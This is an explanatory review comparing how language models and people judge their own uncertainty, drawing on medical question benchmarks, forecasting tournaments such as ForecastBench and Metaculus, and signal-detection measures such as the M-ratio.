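Griot and colleagues published MetaMedQA in 2025 to test models on medical questions where no ordinary answer is right. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, describes it as 1,373 multiple-choice questions, each with four ordinary options and two others, "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer". Most of the questions come from a set written in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

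*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) includes 277 questions with no correct ordinary option. They include questions altered so that none of the four options is right, malformed questions, and 100 questions about the Glianorex, an organ that does not exist. The answer key gives "None of the above" for 115 of the 277 and "I don't know" for the other 162. The paper reports a separate score for each group. Missing-answer recall is the share of the 115 for which a model chose "None of the above", and unknown recall is the share of the 162 for which it chose "I don't know".

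Choosing "None of the above" for good reason requires knowing the subject well enough to see that the right answer is missing. Kadavath and colleagues found that early models picked that option too rarely. Choosing "I don't know" for the Glianorex requires recognizing that nobody could know the answer. Neither score measures how well a model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge, because MetaMedQA, like SelfAware, counts an honest "I don't know" on an ordinary question as wrong. MetaMedQA also doesn't penalize guessing.

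Griot and colleagues argued that language models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho later tested the newer GPT-6 Sol. The table shows its results with medium reasoning, and the last row is calculated from the others:

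| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 56.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Unknown recall | 25.9% | 56.2% | 8.6% |
| Right, all questions except the 162 unknowns | 60% | 89% | 93% |

Missing-answer recall rose from 19.1% for GPT-4.1-nano to 67.8% for GPT-5.5. By these figures, the ability to reject a question improved along with medical knowledge. But GPT-6 Sol, which did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest of the test, recognised only 14 of the 162 questions with missing answers. It got the other 148 wrong, which made up most of its 237 mistakes, and it rated its confidence at 90% or more on 180 of the 237.

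The model seems to have partly detected that these questions were odd. Its AUROC across all 237 mistakes was 0.80, so the AUROC for the 148 unanswerable questions must have been at least 0.68, even if the model separated its other 89 mistakes from its right answers perfectly. It was therefore usually a little less confident when it answered an unanswerable question than when it was right, but not by enough to make it choose "I don't know".

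The wording of the task may explain much of the difference, since a newer model from the same company is unlikely to have become six times worse at this. In the GPT-5.5 study, the model was asked to judge with each answer whether more information was needed, which could have prompted it to look for defects. In the GPT-6 Sol study, the model was asked only for an answer and a probability for each option. Both studies are preprints. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each test once and call their findings preliminary.

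Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did far better on a similar task, though with more help. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed either the right option or the background information from licensing questions and added an option for saying that the answer or information was missing. Opus 4.8 chose that option for 82 of 100 questions in one condition and 80 of 100 in the other. The prompt told the model that this option was available and to select it if appropriate. That notice appeared only when the option was correct, so a model that always followed it would have scored 100. Neither condition included answerable questions, so the results can't show how often the model would wrongly choose the option when a question could be answered.

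The wording of the option can matter too. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Removing the right answer does not remove any information from the question, so a doctor who knows the answer would see that it was missing and might reasonably object to the option the researchers count as correct.

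None of these model results comes with a human score for comparison. Doctors would presumably know that the Glianorex isn't real, or at least that they had never heard of it, but they might still guess out of examination habit. A recall of 9% or 56% is a serious weakness in a medical adviser, but it does not show that people do better, and neither do the results on medical questions in AbstentionBench.

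### Physicians and models on incomplete or inconclusive evidence

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested physicians in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one, a patient is taking a drug that prevents clotting. Such drugs often lead to bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Slightly more than half the questions included an option to seek more information.

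Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. The difference between the physicians and each model was statistically significant. On a question about an unreliable blood pressure reading, o1 recommended measuring on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. However, five people are a small group, the researchers designed the questions to exploit weaknesses they expected in models, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

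Kim and colleagues measured the models' confidence by asking every question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days, and checking how often the answers agreed. Even the best models were overconfident. The physicians answered once and gave no confidence ratings, so they can be compared with the models only on accuracy, where they did better. Some of that advantage may come from knowing when to ask for more information, but the overall score of 66% does not separate those questions from the rest.

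The study by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also used PubMedQA, whose human score is more relevant to uncertainty. The respondent reads a medical paper's summary, with the conclusions removed, and says whether the answer to the research question is yes, no or maybe. GPT-6 Sol answered 78.2% of the 500 questions correctly, compared with 78.0% for a human annotator. But it chose "maybe" for only a quarter of the 55 questions where that was the right answer.

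The annotator probably noticed inconclusive evidence more often. The evidence comes from Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options and writes no text. It too was right 78.4% of the time, and it chose "maybe" for only 27% of the questions that called for it. Its F1, averaged equally over the three answers, was 0.65, compared with 0.72 for the annotator. At equal accuracy, a higher average usually means better results on the rarest answer, which here is "maybe". The 0.72 is a single annotator's score, however, and recognising that a study is inconclusive is closer to judging a question than to judging one's own knowledge.

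### Script concordance tests

Real cases rarely have a "maybe" option, and doctors revise their opinions as results come in. Script concordance tests try to measure how doctors make these revisions. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a format in which each item gives a short case and a hypothesis, then adds one new piece of information, and the respondent rates how it affects the hypothesis. For example, a patient has suddenly become breathless, the hypothesis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new information is that one calf is swollen. On a common version of the scale, −2 means the clot is now much less likely, 0 means no change and +2 means it is much more likely.

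There is no single right answer. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain that the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts. Under the usual scoring rule, the credit for a rating is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular rating. Suppose 15 experts rate the swollen calf:

| Rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
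|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose it | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

Because the panel disagrees, some answers get partial credit and experts don't score 100%. A panel member picked at random would score (9 × 1 + 6 × 0.33) / 15, or about 0.73, on average. A score in the sixties or seventies can therefore be very good, but judging how good requires a comparison with people who took the same items.

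McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such items from ten sets used in several countries. Nine sets had never been released, which makes it less likely that models had seen them in training. The human scores came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified and responsible for patients' care. In the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o had the highest score of four models, at 63.6%. The published version covers ten, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes its results:

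| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models did as well as students or better on several of the sets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All the models scored much lower than they usually do on ordinary medical examinations. This study is one of the largest comparisons of models with clinicians on judgement under uncertainty. The ranking of the human groups makes sense, since the test is supposed to reward experience.

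The scoring may have given the physicians some advantage. Expert panels set the standard, and attending physicians have had much the same training as the panelists. They are likely to share the panelists' habits as well as their insight, including habits in using the scale. The models had to match an unstated convention.

McCoy and colleagues found that models chose extreme ratings too often and rarely rated new information as making no difference. They call this overconfidence. So far the word has meant overestimating one's chance of being right, but here the models rated how far a fact should move a diagnosis. Suppose a finding triples the odds of a clot, so that a probability of 20% becomes 43%. Whether that is "more likely" or "much more likely" depends partly on what the words mean, so a model with exactly the right probabilities could lose points by choosing +2 ("much more likely").

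Scale use is a less convincing explanation when the panel chose 0 and the model chose another rating. In those cases, the model treated an irrelevant fact as evidence. This error matters even if it isn't a failure of self-knowledge, because a doctor who makes it may order a needless test or abandon a correct diagnosis. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask both people and models for a percentage before and after they see the new information.

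The summary suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible, since reasoning models overused strong ratings and o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. AbstentionBench found a similar drawback to reasoning training in two matched pairs of models. But o3, the best model on McCoy and colleagues' test, is also a reasoning model, and the models differ in many ways besides reasoning.

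### Models' stated confidence on medical questions

Researchers have more often asked models directly how sure they are of a medical answer, and in 2024 the replies were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 American medical licensing questions. GPT-3.5 typically claimed 100% confidence and was right about 60% of the time. The AUROC for stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.7 for GPT-4o, the best of the nine. Token probabilities did much better for every model, reaching 0.87 for GPT-4o.

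How a model is asked for its confidence changes the result. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to divide 100% among the four options. GPT-4o was underconfident, getting 74% of its answers right with an average confidence of 63%. GPT-3.5 was still overconfident by 33 points. GPT-4o's average confidence was only 5.4 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, and the small model Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

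Newer models are better calibrated on ordinary examination questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from Indian medical examinations, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered each question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

| Model | Right | Calibration error |
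|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the fifth best calibrated, so a model chosen for its examination score may not give reliable confidence ratings. Averaged over the models, calibration error ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues did not control for the difficulty of the questions, and differences in difficulty may explain much of that range.

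Much of the 6-point calibration error for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the two best models, could be due to chance. The researchers calculated the error within each specialty, from only 100 questions each, and then averaged the results. If a perfectly calibrated model is right 90% of the time and always states 90%, chance alone will produce an average error of about 2.4 points on 100 questions. If its ratings fall into four equal groups, the error from chance rises to nearly 5 points.

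Boie and colleagues also overstate what a large calibration error means when they write that an error of 10 points translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. Calibration error counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so a model that states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time would have the same 10-point error but be wrong in only one decision in 20.

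GPT-6 Sol's results on MetaMedQA show that good calibration on standard questions does not carry over to all medical tasks. When the model put its confidence between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41% of the time. A user who had learned to trust such ratings on standard questions would be badly misled on these.

On some tests, models are too cautious. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model's performance on 45 invented cases that vary in how strong, conflicting or incomplete the evidence is. The model chose the right diagnosis 93.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 78.4%. Its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell when information was missing, and its AUROC was 0.88. This is good evidence that models have some metacognition, but the cases were invented and most were easy for the model. Newer GPT models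 were not consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses

None of these studies asked doctors to rate their confidence on the same questions, so the human data for the comparison have to come from other studies. In a 2013 study, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians got about 55% of the diagnoses right in the easier cases and about 6% in the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

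If those ratings are read as probabilities, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. They used a simple scale, so this reading treats their ratings as more precise than they are. The physicians were less confident on the harder cases, but not by nearly enough. People usually show this pattern on hard questions, and the older models in the study by Omar and colleagues showed a similar one. With two cases at each level, the exact figures depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose.

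The radiology residents look much better, because the questions they declined were the ones they could not answer. But they were answering true-or-false questions, where a doctor can notice that nothing comes to mind. A misleading case suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, so the doctor may not notice any gap in their knowledge.

GPT-6 Sol's confidence on difficult cases was nearer to its accuracy. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave it 915 diagnostic questions based on case reports from leading journals. It answered 82.4% correctly, and its confidence averaged 90.8% and had an AUROC of 0.77. On 33 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where readers vote on the diagnosis without saying how sure they are, an average of 31% of votes went to the right answer, and GPT-6 Sol scored about 51 percentage points higher.

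GPT-6 Sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 8 points, compared with 58 points for the physicians on Meyer and colleagues' harder cases. These figures don't show that the model judges itself better than doctors do, because the physicians were almost always wrong on those cases, while the model was right 82% of the time and so could not have been overconfident by more than 18 points. To compare them on this, researchers would need cases on which the model fails as often as the doctors do.

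## Forecasts of results nobody can look up

Forecasting avoids several of the problems in the medical comparisons. If the question is whether a ceasefire will still hold in three months, no model can have memorised the answer and no expert panel has to decide it. Each forecast is a probability, so researchers don't have to compare a person's confidence rating with a token probability, and they can apply the same scoring rule to people and models. The football and Academy Award predictions that Cash and colleagues studied had these advantages, but they covered only part of one sports season and a single ceremony.

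People and models may still forecast under different conditions. A model without a search tool can't read this week's news, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, argues that search may be the most important part of forecasting. One side may spend days on a question while the other spends minutes. Some comparisons also set a single forecaster against a crowd's combined forecast, which is usually more accurate.

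Events can also be uncertain in themselves. Someone who knows everything about a fair coin will still give heads a 50% chance, as will someone who knows nothing about it. Statisticians call the coin's own unpredictability aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. A single forecast doesn't show which kind it reflects.

### Splitting the Brier score

If an event has a chance q of happening and a forecaster says p, the expected Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better) is

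q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second term is aleatoric uncertainty, which even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. It is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance of happening.

Nobody knows q for a single event, but researchers can group the forecasts by stated probability, as they do for calibration error. Let wₖ be the share of all forecasts in group k, fₖ the probability stated in that group, oₖ the share of its events that happened, and ō the share of all events that happened. Then

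Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures discrimination. The formula subtracts the second sum because forecasts are better when they separate likely events from unlikely ones. The last term depends only on the questions.

Suppose Ana and Tom forecast the same 100 events, 40 of which happen:

| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
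| Lower forecasts | 30% for 50 events, of which 15 happen | 10% for 60 events, of which 12 happen |
| Higher forecasts | 50% for 50 events, of which 25 happen | 90% for 40 events, of which 28 happen |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.022 |
| Discrimination | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Term for the questions | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.230 | 0.202 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated. Tom is overconfident at both ends, since 20% of his "10%" events happen and only 70% of his "90%" events do. He still has the better Brier score, because his forecasts are much better than hers at separating events that happen from events that don't. If he changed his forecasts to 20% and 70%, his score would improve to 0.180.

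### BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between experts and models in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but different results, such as a decrease changed to an increase. Experts and models had to pick the real version. The results were already in print, so this was not quite forecasting, but the researchers left out any trial in which an expert recognised the study.

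The test, BrainBench, had 200 such pairs. The 171 neuroscientists made 1,011 choices in total, about five per pair, and were right 63.4% of the time. Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts' average. Counting only answers from people whose self-rated expertise on the pair was in the top 20% raised the human figure to only 66.2%. Models tuned for conversation did worse than the versions they were built from.

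The models did not write their answers. Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of t tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. The researchers took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the size of the difference as its confidence. The experts rated their confidence on a slider that ran from "lower" to "higher", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

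Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence, divided them into equal groups (20 for each model) and found that accuracy rose from the least confident group to the most confident. This was true of both experts and models, so both had some sense of which answers were likely to be right. The paper calls this calibration, but the test measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 60% of the time in its lowest group and 95% in its highest would show the same slope whether its confidence ran from 60% to 95% or from 99% to 100%. Nobody can say whether the experts or the models were too confident, because the models' confidence was measured as a difference in perplexity and the experts' as a position on an unnumbered slider, and neither is a probability.

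The real summaries might have been in the models' training data. To check, the researchers compared each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a text compresses badly but the model predicts it well (low perplexity), the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern and the BrainBench items did not. However, for models with known training data, articles in the training set gave much the same results as articles outside it, so the check could easily miss a summary that appeared once in training.

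Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test items, and it still beat the experts.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that keeps adding questions about future events. On its first 1,000 questions, models did significantly worse than the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Superforecasters are known for their discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not. In a 2015 study cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), they did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary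 forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Language models have overtaken the public at forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median forecast of ordinary participants had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model.

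Half of the questions in each round are market questions, taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from sources such as share prices. The main measure is now the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √b), where b is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. As Epoch AI explains, a score of 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than an uninformed guess.

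In early July 2026 the superforecasters led overall with 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, a company whose own model was fourth with 67.7. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best of these systems, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, so a chatbot alone may not do as well.

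The most recent figures, which are for market questions, come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with a published method. On 11 August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The human score comes from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had been resolved, and the AI systems answered different questions.

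To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so they were 0.0173 better. Cassi was 0.0220 better than the market on its questions, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Given that interval, its 0.0047 lead over the superforecasters is far too small to show that it was the better forecaster.

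The published index then adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, which changes over time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported index scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. The superforecasters' score has since fallen by nearly five points because the pool of questions became harder, even though their forecasts have not changed. AI systems did improve over those months. Calculating back from the April figures shows that the best system was slightly worse than the market at that time.

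Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, respondents pointed out that AI systems can enter repeatedly, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. They also thought many questions favour whoever has better access to data. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

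ForecastBench also has something close to an "I don't know" option. For each market question, the superforecasters and many of the models could see the market price from when the organisers drew up the question. A forecaster with nothing to add could have submitted that price, which by Dominus's calculation would have scored 70.9. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than this. The benchmark's own test models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. When given the price, these models typically changed it for the worse and would have done better by deferring to the market. Cassi and the superforecasters improved on the price.

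### Metaculus tournaments

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that by mid-2027 AI models would pass its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their excellent records. Its tournaments provide a fairer comparison than ForecastBench because people and AI systems forecast the same questions over the same months.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so both forecasts came from groups. Because the bots were chosen on separate questions, any lucky forecasts that helped a bot get onto the team did not also count toward the team's score.

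The Pros still had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half. But clock time is a poor measure of effort. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

If a yes-or-no question resolves as yes, the bot team's score is

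100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

so zero means that both teams gave the outcome the same probability. An average of −20 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the bots typically gave it about 57%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest season to the series:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
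| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. By summer 2026, the bots' probability would have been only a fraction of a point below the Pros' 70%. But the interval is wider than in spring, so either team could still have a modest advantage.

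Individual Pros did better than this suggests, since four of them beat every bot in the summer and nine of the ten did in the spring. Combining bots into teams improved their scores, but only when the members were good. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

More reasoning also improved forecasts. Metaculus ran eight models in a standard and a higher-reasoning version, with the same instructions, and the higher-reasoning version did better every time. But in AbstentionBench, reasoning training made two models less willing to abstain. That does less harm in forecasting, because a forecaster always has to give a number.

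Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. They took first, second and fifth place in the summer of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. Telling the Future compares such successes to exhibition matches, because the cup isn't a strict head-to-head contest.

### Calibration and the limits of prediction

None of these scores separates calibration from discrimination, and the human samples are too small to separate the two well. Dividing the superforecasters' 57 market questions into five groups would leave about 11 questions in each, far too few to tell miscalibration from luck.

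The evidence about bots is better because they have made many more forecasts. In two earlier seasons, a standard correction to the bots' stated probabilities improved their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The correction leaves the order of a bot's forecasts unchanged, so the improvement comes from calibration. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by a similar amount, 0.020, in October 2025. The two figures come from different systems and questions, but they suggest that poor calibration could account for a substantial part of such a gap.

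The spring tournament gives weaker evidence about the Pros. They outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. That would happen if the Pros' forecasts were slightly bolder, gaining a little when they were right and losing a lot when they were wrong. It could also happen if the Pros missed some news on a few questions.

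Similar scores may also mean that both sides are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets for sports results and film earnings had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. If most of the remaining error comes from chance, two forecasters can have nearly the same Brier score even though one judges its own knowledge much better. The blog's author nevertheless sees about a 70% chance that AI systems will forecast far better than the best people.

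Forecasts that depend on a condition, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are harder for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier. Researchers interviewed for the article expected that the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

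## Separating self-knowledge from knowledge of the subject

Confidence can rise and fall with accuracy for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. One reason is knowledge of the subject, because a respondent with better evidence for each answer can more easily tell right answers from wrong ones. Another is a general sense of which questions are hard. A student who expects to fail a question about an obscure treaty, only because most people would, may well be right without having considered what she herself knows.

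Differences in knowledge and shared difficulty can each make a comparison between people and models misleading. For example, Claude Sonnet's higher AUROC in the trivia study by Cash and colleagues could have come entirely from its greater knowledge. Researchers correct for knowledge with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception. They correct for shared difficulty by checking whether a respondent's confidence predicts its own results better than it predicts anyone else's.

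### From d′ to the M-ratio

Signal detection theory starts with a task that has two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. Suppose a person says "written" for 84% of the written sentences (the hit rate) and for 16% of the spoken ones (the false-alarm rate). Her sensitivity, d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, her d′ is 2.0. Someone who says "written" more readily might have a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. His d′ is also 2.0, because he can tell the two kinds of sentence apart equally well and merely leans towards one answer.

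The theory assumes that each sentence gives the respondent some amount of internal evidence for "written". The amounts for spoken and written sentences form two overlapping bell curves with centres d′ apart, and the respondent says "written" when the evidence passes a cutoff. An ideal respondent would be more confident the further the evidence is from the cutoff. Most mistakes happen near the cutoff, so this respondent would be less confident when wrong, and we can calculate how much less for any d′.

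Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. It is the d′ that an ideal respondent would need to produce the confidence ratings that the actual respondent gave. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information that went into the answers. At 0.5, the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal respondent with half the d′.

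The following example is invented. Its accuracy and AUROC figures are based on the assumption that neither respondent favours one answer and that both give finely graded confidence ratings.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 93% |
| Meta-d′ | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| M-ratio | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of an ideal respondent with the same d′ | 0.80 | 0.90 |

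The model separates its errors from its right answers slightly better than the person does. But an ideal respondent with the model's sensitivity would reach an AUROC of 0.90, so the model's ratings leave out much of the information it has. The person is close to the limit for her own sensitivity, so by this measure she has better self-knowledge. The model is still the better choice for someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check.

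### Two signal-detection studies of models

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested three models on three tasks of this kind. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. With each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first task had 20,000 sentences and the others had 10,000 each. The table gives M-ratios, with AUROC in brackets.

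| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) |
| Spoken or written | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.77 (0.67) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.55) |

All three models used most of the information they had, but never all of it. Spoken and written sentences were harder for GPT-5 than positive and negative ones (its d′ was 2.3 compared with 3.2). Its AUROC was therefore much lower, but its M-ratio hardly changed, so the drop in AUROC doesn't indicate worse self-assessment. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

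A decent M-ratio doesn't guarantee useful ratings, though. Mistral's meta-d′ on the missing "the" was 0.86, which would give an AUROC of about 0.64 if its confidence ratings were finely graded. Its actual AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance, probably because outside the first task Mistral used essentially two points of the scale, so most of its right and wrong answers had the same rating.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, analysed a much larger set of answers from much smaller models. Four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, giving 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence by token probability. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used the M-ratio, but Cacioli dropped it in the July version because the questions were open-ended. A model that has to name a capital city isn't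 choosing between two answers, so it has no d′ in the required sense. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two answers doesn't solve this, because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does.

Cacioli instead measures the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. If half of a model's answers are right, there is one bit of uncertainty about each. Suppose its confidence divides them into two equal groups, one 80% right and the other 20% right. That leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per answer, so confidence has removed 28% of the original bit. On the main set of questions, the share across the four models ranged from 15% for Gemma-2, the most accurate, to 30% for the base version of Llama 3, the least accurate. Keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised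 Llama's accuracy from 48% to 74% and Gemma's from 63% to 80%.

This measure adjusts for how many answers were right, but it only partly removes the effect of subject knowledge because, unlike the M-ratio, it doesn't compare confidence with the best an ideal respondent could do. It ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC did.

The July version also withdraws an earlier finding that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. The four models' ranking on one measure had been the exact reverse of their ranking on the other. The program that marked the answers often missed a correct one inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third for informative confidence, and the link with accuracy disappeared on a second set of questions. About 18% of the answers that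 the new program rejects are actually correct, so the new ranking is also uncertain.

Neither study tested people, so there is no human M-ratio from the same task to compare with a model's 0.65 or 0.90. A human M-ratio from a different experiment would be a poor substitute.

### Weaknesses of the M-ratio

Taking an M-ratio from another experiment would be risky because the ratio depends on more than self-knowledge. In theory, it does not depend on d′ or on a general tendency towards high or low confidence, but Servajean and Servajean cite recent research that disputes this. They also cite evidence that the number of points on the confidence scale affects the result. The calculation relies on the two bell curves having the same width, which may not be true. However, a broad comparison of measures in the same literature recommends the M-ratio as a default.

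The M-ratio is hard to estimate when a task is very hard or very easy. People in the trivia study got 52% of the two-choice questions right, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1. Because the M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, an error of 0.1 in meta-d′ would change it by about 1. On an easy task, respondents make too few errors to show how confidence differs between right and wrong answers. A respondent with GPT-5's sensitivity on the positive and negative sentences makes only about 11 errors in 200. Servajean and Servajean could solve this for GPT-5 by submitting 20,000 sentences, but no human volunteer would complete that many.

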